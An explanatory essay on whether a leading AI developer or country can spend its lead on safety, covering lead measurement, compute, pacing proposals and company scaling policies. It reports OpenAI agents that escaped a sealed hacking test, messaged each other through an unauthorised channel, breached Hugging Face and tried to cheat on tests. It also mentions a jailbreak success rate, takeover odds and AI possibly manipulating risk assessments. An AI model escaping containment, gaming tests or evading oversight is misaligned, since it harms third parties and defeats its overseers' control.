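# When a lead in AI justifies slowing down

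## What a lead is and how it could allow delay

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. The best known are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta), and their main foreign rivals are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Several leaders of these companies think their products could do grave harm, either because criminals misuse them or because the systems escape human control. They also fear what would happen if a competitor reached the next stage first. One proposal for responding to both fears relies on the fact that some developer or country is usually ahead. The leader could spend part of its lead time on safety and still remain ahead.

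Whether that works depends on what "ahead" means, and people who write about the AI race use the word for quite different quantities.

### Months, scores and chips

A *lead* usually means the number of months the nearest rival needs to reach the leader's present level. Luisa Rodriguez gives a typical figure in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, where she reports that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

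A *capability gap* is the difference in what two parties' systems can do at one moment, measured in points on a test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best public American model in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Converting those 18 points into months requires assuming how fast the leader's score rises. At a hypothetical rate of two points a month, the gap is nine months, and at three points it is six. So when AI progress speeds up, a laggard can be fewer months behind even if the gap in points stays the same. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. Artificial Analysis had changed its index a few weeks before, and the Chinese models did somewhat worse on the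 tests it added.

Analysts usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. The laggard might need a different amount of time to catch up if the leader stopped. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the raw US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. The difference comes from *drafting*, the progress that a laggard makes because it follows a leader. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. In ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, drafting includes copied outputs, training data that gets cheaper after a few months, published techniques and theft. The most discussed form is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of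 a stronger one.

*Compute* means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. An advantage in compute is measured as a ratio rather than in time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times China's compute and regards this, rather than a few months in research, as the real American advantage. ChinaTalk cites a ratio of sixteen from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that compared the compute available to the top American and Chinese labs, including chips the Chinese labs rent abroad. Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models.

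More chips speed up research, but less than proportionally, because researchers can run only some of their work in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. Compute is also used to run finished systems, and a lead measured in months doesn't reflect this use. If two countries had equally good models but one had nine times the chips, that country could put roughly nine times as many AI workers into its economy or armed forces.

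### Companies and states

An American AI company's nearest rival is usually another American company. On the index that put Claude Fable 5.2 so far above Kimi, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between the two. Anthropic could therefore be many months ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of its closest competitor.

A country's lead is the lead of its best developer over the best foreign one. If the leading company slows alone, it loses its own place long before its country loses much of its lead, because the next domestic company moves to the front. A government can slow all its developers together with a *common rule*, a speed limit that binds every competitor at once, and can then use the country's whole lead over its foreign rival. A company can only limit itself or try to reach an agreement with the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive warns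 that some such agreements are legally difficult and need government support (Amodei, 2026).

### Slower development and slower deployment

*Pacing* means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. Parrack gives the example of capping the compute that labs may use for research while they keep serving customers. The AI Futures Project suggests a more detailed version, in which American companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave about 5% for making models more capable. If the customers' share rose to 100%, pacing would become a pause, because no compute would remain for training.

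In a *release delay*, a company holds a finished model back from users, for instance for safety tests, while it trains the next one. This addresses different dangers than slowing development does, because *deployment* covers any use of a system, whether by the public, by armed forces or inside the company that built it. American labs often use their strongest models internally for months before release. If AI systems speed up the building of their own successors (*recursive self-improvement*), the speedup comes from this internal use, and delaying public release does nothing to slow it. Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals would address this directly by allowing companies to use AI in their AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.

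The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the difference can matter. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

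OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release, and names agents trying to cheat on their tests as a primary cause. A longer wait before public release would not have affected that model, but slower development or a better-sealed test might have. OpenAI's own remedies mostly concern containment (stronger isolation, more monitoring and tighter control over access to its models), though it also accepts "pacing capabilities when needed".

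### The argument and what people conclude from it

People who want a leader to make use of its lead reason roughly as follows.

1. Building or deploying the next systems at full speed carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Extra time, if people spend it on safety, reduces that risk.
3. The leader can lose some time without being overtaken.
4. Being overtaken would be worse than carrying on at full speed.

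The lead matters only because of the last of these. Someone who thinks the danger is the same whoever builds the system has no reason to ask who is ahead, because a risk that justifies slowing down in first place also justifies it in second. For those who think the system would be more dangerous if a rival built it, the size of the lead limits the length of the delay.

The value of extra time depends on what people do with it, which is why Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, but makes sense now. The AI Futures Project estimates, "for the sake of example", that going at full speed from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts would bring a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under strict risk limits, with the US still ahead of China, it puts the chance at around 40%. These are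 guesses by people who already take the danger very seriously, and they aren't based on experiments. But they show that someone can expect a large risk to remain even after a successful slowdown.

People draw three conclusions from premises like these, often without saying which one they mean. The weakest is that a leader *may* slow down, meaning that it could do so without losing its position. Parrack argues for this in the case of the US. He takes the safety case as given and considers only this question, so someone could agree with him and still prefer full speed.

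A leader that can slow down should do so only if the reduction in risk outweighs the downsides of delay, including lost revenue, medical advances that arrive later, and the chance that the lead was smaller than it looked.

The claim that a leader has *no need to escalate* is different. *Escalation* means answering a rival, or the fear of one, with faster building, wider military use or threats. Someone who sees no special danger in AI could still think that a country far enough ahead need not match its rival's every move. A country can also slow its research and still escalate. Parrack argues, in part, that a US that paces its research could still field several AI defenders for every AI attacker China deploys. A rival might well see slower research combined with a much larger deployed force as an escalation.

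### The simplest arithmetic

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and runs at a fraction *v* of full speed for *T* months. In that time it makes as much progress as *vT* months at full speed would bring. The rival, if its speed does not change, makes *T* months' worth. The lead that remains is

*L* − (1 − *v*)*T*

If a developer with a seven-month lead works at half speed for a year, its lead shrinks to 7 − 0.5 × 12 = 1 month. After two more months at half speed, its rival catches up.

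The same leader could instead stop outright for seven months, or run at three-quarters speed for 28. Each of these schedules puts the leader seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. Whatever speed *v* the leader chooses, the total delay cannot exceed *L*. On this arithmetic, a seven-month lead cannot provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for before models reach critical levels of capability. This is why some are interested in lengthening the lead first, or in agreements that slow the rival as well. The AI Futures Project thinks that pacing within the US could gain at most a year or so, and that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

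Few leaders would plan to use up their whole lead, so a cautious one would keep some of it in reserve. If it insists on staying three months ahead, its seven-month lead allows eight months at half speed instead of fourteen. Nobody has settled how big the reserve should be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, recalls asking people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and getting no clear answer.

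In the formula, *v* is the speed of progress, not the share of compute that the leader keeps. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, as ChinaTalk points out, so a lab that gives up half its chips loses less than half its speed. If the relation behind Parrack's estimate (3.5 times the compute, 1.9 times the speed) held for cuts as well, a lab with half its compute would keep about 70% of its speed. A year at that pace would use up 3.6 months of its lead, compared with six months if its speed fell by half.

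The weakest assumption is that the rival's speed is fixed. A laggard that relies on the leader's advances will slow down somewhat when the leader does, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But a laggard that steals the leader's newest model can erase the whole lead overnight, in which case the value of *v* hardly matters.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By the end of the month, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter does not mention the attack. Its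 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that automated AI research might outrun human understanding and control, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is far greater than the letter admits, called it "softpedaling". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to agree on a common pacing framework at once, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Amodei's essay followed about a week later, and Altman publicly agreed that the frontier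 needed pacing. But Amodei's condition was that American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese labs remain free to advance, so the size of the American lead would limit how much they could slow down. The Indian Express described this condition as the biggest obstacle to his plan.

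## The case for building a lead and spending it on safety

Amodei's condition, that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, rests on an argument that predates the events of 2026. The argument is that the US should get well ahead and then give up part of its lead to improve safety.

### A margin for error

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI might match human researchers by about 2027, and that automated researchers would then quickly build *superintelligence*, AI far beyond human ability, in an "intelligence explosion". Developers would face new problems controlling their systems. They might have to pause for six months, for example, or move much of their compute to *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

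A country can spend its lead on safety only if its rival isn't about to overtake it. Aschenbrenner expected that with a two-month lead, the US would race through the whole transition for fear that China would finish first. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of its advantage. He therefore wrote that every month of lead matters for safety as well as for military power.

Aschenbrenner thought it fanciful to hope for a treaty instead. In the 1980s, the US and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheats on an AI treaty for that long could win everything. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the US to offer a deal only once it was clearly going to win. The US would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would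 share the peaceful benefits, and in return they would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. His precedent was the American offer of help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted non-proliferation.

Aschenbrenner's military premise is in tension with his safety argument. If a lead of months can be decisive, giving up six months is very risky, and a leader needs a two-year lead mainly so that enough of it remains afterwards. The losing side also has a reason to attack the leader's data centres while it still can, and Aschenbrenner expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. He thought the American lead was insecure because Chinese spies could easily steal the labs' methods, so his most urgent demand was to secure the labs.

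### Chips as the source of the lead

Amodei reached a similar position in defending export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. In January 2025, DeepSeek's models came close to American ones at a lower cost, which raised doubts about whether the controls worked. Amodei replied that the controls had become even more important, because they keep "democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". According to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*, he argued that DeepSeek's savings fitted the usual fall in AI costs and that the company had obtained tens of thousands of high-end chips before the rules tightened.

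He connected the chips to safety in an interview with ChinaTalk early that year. Opponents of AI laws argued that if the US slowed itself down, China would jump ahead, and Amodei called this "absolutely correct". But he also thought that a close race was dangerous in itself and that developers had to guard against the systems they were building. He proposed using export controls to build a lead first. If the US were two years ahead, perhaps it could spend six months of that on making its own systems safe. He added that the plan might be futile.

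Anthropic kept arguing for chip controls. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified on its behalf to a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two futures. In one, the US stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres and disrupts distillation. By 2028 its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, the US leaves these channels open, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

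Anthropic argues that the first future would be safer because, in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also says Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When an American government centre tried a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Finally, Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the US has a large advantage.

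These figures support the view that a Chinese lead would be worse for safety than an American one. They don't show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful, which the argument also depends on. The paper proposes several uses for the lead, including setting international rules, deterring aggression and bargaining with Beijing, but it doesn't propose using the lead to slow down.

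### Amodei's plan for pacing

Four months later, Amodei's main proposal was to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI, and he feared that it would outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

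He wants companies to use the extra time for better alignment, longer testing and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Companies give independent evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same sort of access as employees. The evaluators check how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. This would let others verify a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
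2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They start voluntarily, because laws take time.
3. The US and its allies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The size of the lead limits how far the second step can go. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" while they slow down. In practice this means tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation.

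The plan relies on the lead for both time and bargaining power. The third step needs China to take American proposals seriously, which Anthropic expects to be easiest when the American advantage is large. But the second step reduces that advantage by using some of the lead for delay. Aschenbrenner avoided this problem by leaving the deal until the US had nearly won.

### The speed limit in the November sequel

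In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general requirement to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that relays many of the essay's details.

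During the wait, researchers could keep using older models, so the lab would lose only the extra speed the new one would have given it. A 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of a lab's research for a quarter of the time if the lab finished one model a year, but would leave its researchers always a generation behind if it finished one every 90 days. The rule would therefore slow a lab most when AI was improving fastest, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

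The sequel also treats a lead as a source of influence. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. This works better for the company in front, but he concedes that being in front also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still have some of this influence from behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to race for first place.

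According to thezvi, Amodei says little about China, but he thinks the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supports three bills on chip controls. In 2025 his example was a two-year lead, but Freedom Bunker reports that he now thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns the lead. thezvi, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, a bigger lead wouldn't change his mind either.

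### The AI Futures Project's two plans

The AI Futures Project expects far greater danger than Amodei does and would use more of the lead. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives four options, the simplest of which is a temporary pause. The government could then move to either the compute quotas or the nine-month rule for AI used in research. The project's preferred option, a cap on risk, is also the hardest to carry out. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the law would set a maximum. The project gives about 1% a month as an example, and points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

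The cap is so high because of the lead. The AI Futures Project suggests setting it at the level the US could achieve on its own. Regulators would tighten it if China introduced similar rules and relax it if China sped up. The amount of danger the law permits would therefore depend partly on how close the nearest rival was.

Some people worry that slowing down would let China win. The authors reply that the US can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. That only works if the American government sees the threat in time. They also argue that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing to superhuman AI might give it to China almost immediately. If the US held capabilities back while it rushed to improve security, it might have a larger lead when a lead matters most.

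They are confident that aggressive pacing makes sense from about when AI fully automates coding. Their median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They argue that time gained later is worth more because more capable AI can help with safety work. They disagree about whether to pace aggressively today, but all want to pilot a milder version now.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses the lead differently. It recommends a plan through a story in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the plan as "slow everything down". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies in several countries would reach similar levels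 of capability, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead. The companies would also publish their frontier research, and if the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the chips added since it began.

Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible, while Plan A would give it up in exchange for a much longer delay. The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend that the US do this alone. In its domestic proposals, companies would publish only their safety research, because publishing everything would help China.

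Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares how much time different arrangements might provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation could give ten years, a lead secured by the US government one to three years, and a single company willing to use its own lead two to nine months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, supporters of this last approach advise a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead to spend most of its lead on a pause at a critical stage. Even then, they write, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

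### Slowing down and pulling ahead at the same time

A country that slows down can still extend its lead if its rival slows down more. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and works at 75% of full speed for a year. If export controls and the loss of models to copy hold the rival to 60%, the lead grows to 8.8 months. If the rival works at 90%, the lead shrinks to 5.2 months.

Anthropic has some grounds for thinking that the US can hold China back. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Slowing American AI development would also leave Chinese labs with weaker American models to distil or steal. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down and keeping the American lead are more compatible than many people think.

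Qian notes that people also hope to widen the lead by pushing American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. But Amodei wants to slow that progress down, so a consistent version of his plan has to get its extra lead by holding China back.

Anthropic expected a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028, and only if the US acted soon. Amodei's warning about swarms of agents concerned the 6 to 12 months after September 2026. That lead would roughly cover the "extra year or two" he hopes for, but it might come after the period when he most wants to slow down. The controls would also hold back companies whose government he wants as a partner in his third step.

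### How large a lead would be enough

Several of these writers give numbers, but they use them for different purposes.

| Source | Lead | Time to spend on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Two years is healthy, two months leaves no margin | Six months, as an example |
| Amodei in ChinaTalk, 2025 | Two years, as an example | Six months |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | One to three years for a government, two to nine months for a company | The time the lead provides |
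| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | No figure |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Four to eight months, or about a year if the US halted | At most a year or so |
| Amodei, September 2026 | As large as possible | No more than the lead |

None of these is a threshold at which the US should start to slow down. Aschenbrenner and, in 2025, Amodei both described a two-year lead and a six-month delay, which would use a quarter of the lead. A quarter of the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei now sees would be six weeks to three months, far less than the year or two he hopes for.

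Qian thinks the lack of a threshold does harm. Judging by American policy, she writes, the implicit answer to how large a lead should be is "the larger, the better". Since any lead could be larger, officials can always give "get ahead first" as a reason to put off regulation.

The AI Futures Project has the best reply to this. Its plan doesn't require knowing in advance how large a lead is enough, because the government could begin with a modest slowdown, measure what happens and adjust. The group also thinks the government could start today, with almost no preparation. Amodei's answer is weaker, though he now says the existing lead is large enough for some precautions. Neither gives a figure at which the US should stop slowing down and speed up again.

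### Whether anyone has spent a lead on safety

Governments have not yet spent a lead on safety. Anthropic credits three successive American administrations with protecting the country's advantage in chips, but Amodei was still asking Congress for a speed limit at the end of November 2026. Amodei can reply that restraint would have achieved little while models were still weak. That makes the years before 2026 a poor test of whether the US would spend its lead, but it also means nobody has seen the plan work.

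Companies have done a little more. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and would extend the delay if the results weren't good enough by January. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

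This is the clearest example so far of a developer giving up time for safety, but the account comes from the company itself, and the delay had not ended when Amodei described it. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi reads the record as showing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases circumstances left it little choice.

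Embedded evaluators could settle part of this by checking how a company used the time. Anthropic had begun working with them by November. But according to thezvi, the labs had not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

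## Company promises to delay only when ahead

Anthropic postponed its next model voluntarily. AI companies have also published rules that set in advance how they would respond to a rival's progress. To write such a rule, a company has to decide whether its position in the race should affect its actions, and in which direction.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In an early example, OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI would turn into a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the details to later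 agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI would have to keep this promise only if it were behind. If it did keep it, the leader would have one fewer competitor and could spend more time on safety without losing its lead. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project deserved help and how close it was to succeeding. The promise would also have little effect if the two were tied, because a company in that position can always believe it will succeed first.

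### Anthropic's first policy and its exceptions

Five years later, Anthropic took an approach that gave little weight to rivals. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards. It promised to pause development and deployment if they weren't ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

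Taken alone, that sentence is a promise to pause whatever anyone else does, and many people understood it that way. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, points out that the policy always had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from 2024, made the exception much wider. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also press the American government to regulate.

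METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, had advised companies in 2023 to include an exception of this kind. It wanted companies that used the exception to admit openly to employees, directors and the authorities that they were doing so and that their work was no longer safe.

By 2024 at the latest, Anthropic's promise depended on its rivals, but not yet on who was ahead. A careless rival could free Anthropic from its duty even if the rival was behind, as long as it was about to reach the same threshold.

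### Why Anthropic dropped the general promise

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on February 24, 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Because the evidence was so ambiguous, Anthropic could not use the thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth.

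No single company could put in place the safeguards that the old policy implied for stronger models, either. On the research institute RAND's scale of security levels for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the highest level, SL5, is described as "currently not possible".

The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Most of the hardest requirements, including protection against theft by powerful states,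 are in the recommendations.

This argument holds only if rivals are close behind. If nobody else could build a comparable model soon, Anthropic could pause without losing the lead to someone less careful. The company retained a commitment to delay in that case, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### Appendix A clause by clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, has the same three scenarios as version 3.0.

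| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
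| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic is committed only to doing what it has promised regardless of what others do, such as keeping its existing protections, and to trying to copy any practical improvement.

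Both duties to delay begin at a late stage, when models are **"highly capable."** Under version 3.0, a model met this standard if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed (or Anthropic expects it to), plausibly because AI is automating research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

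Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if the pace held steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Williams and Freund called the original definition a very high bar.

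The lead clause requires a delay only if the model can speed up AI research by the specified amount. If Anthropic were a year ahead with a model that could hack into most computer systems but could not speed up research that much, the clause would not require a delay.

Anthropic must have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It would have to show that competitors have no plans to do so, though these companies use their strongest models internally for months before anyone outside sees them. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies.

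Anthropic's duty to delay starts only when it has clear evidence, but ends as soon as it stops believing that it has a significant lead. Doubt about what rivals are doing therefore counts against delay in both decisions. A rule designed for caution would have put the burden of proof on the decision not to delay.

A **"strong argument"** should run "along the lines of" Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. For models at this level, a developer should show that using the model or stealing its weights would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including users backed by a leading state and malicious insiders, even the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are unlikely for other reasons to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence here, because AI systems may by then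 have done much of the research behind the risk assessment and could have manipulated it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. An outside reviewer must examine the risk report on a highly capable model only if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, has also been able to request an outside review. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally make these judgements about all developers.

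Anthropic gives no number for "a significant lead" and doesn't specify whether it would measure the lead in months, test scores or some other way. Its competitors include other American companies, so it cannot count the much longer American lead over China as its own.

Delaying also shrinks the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead of its nearest rival and regards three months as the smallest significant lead. If it stops completely, its duty to delay ends after two months, whether or not it has a strong argument by then. If it works at half speed, the duty lasts four months.

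In version 3.0, this appendix did not mention pausing outside the three scenarios. In version 3.1, from April 2, Anthropic added that it may also hold back from training or deploying models in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The company described this as mostly a clarification. The addition allows Anthropic to be more careful than the table requires but does not oblige it to be.

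The policy also lets Anthropic go ahead partly because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Anthropic calls this reasoning a marginal risk analysis. If it judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk across the industry, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' in its risk report. The board and the trust must approve the report if the argument plays a major role in it. A company far ahead would find this argument hard to make, because no other company would yet have a model that posed the danger.

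### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless

OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

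This clause doesn't depend on whether OpenAI is ahead. A competitor that reached the High level a year after OpenAI could trigger it. The clause also doesn't allow OpenAI to relax its rules merely because a careful competitor is about to overtake it.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, Google DeepMind observes that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It therefore treats these safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and its own adoption may depend on whether others do something similar. Anthropic gave similar reasoning a year later. Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Google DeepMind's requires the company to delay because it is ahead.

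OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it if a rival is careless. Anthropic used to do the same. According to Williams and Freund, it now starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches would lead to much the same behaviour if every company knew what the others were doing. When companies are unsure, each keeps its starting standard, which for Anthropic is now the lower one.

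### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP and had worked with METR on the original idea. He says these policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to give lawmakers something to build on, and that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a main purpose. He did think the policies might lead a few developers far ahead of the rest to slow down somewhat. He wishes the first RSP had not looked so much like a promise to pause unilaterally.

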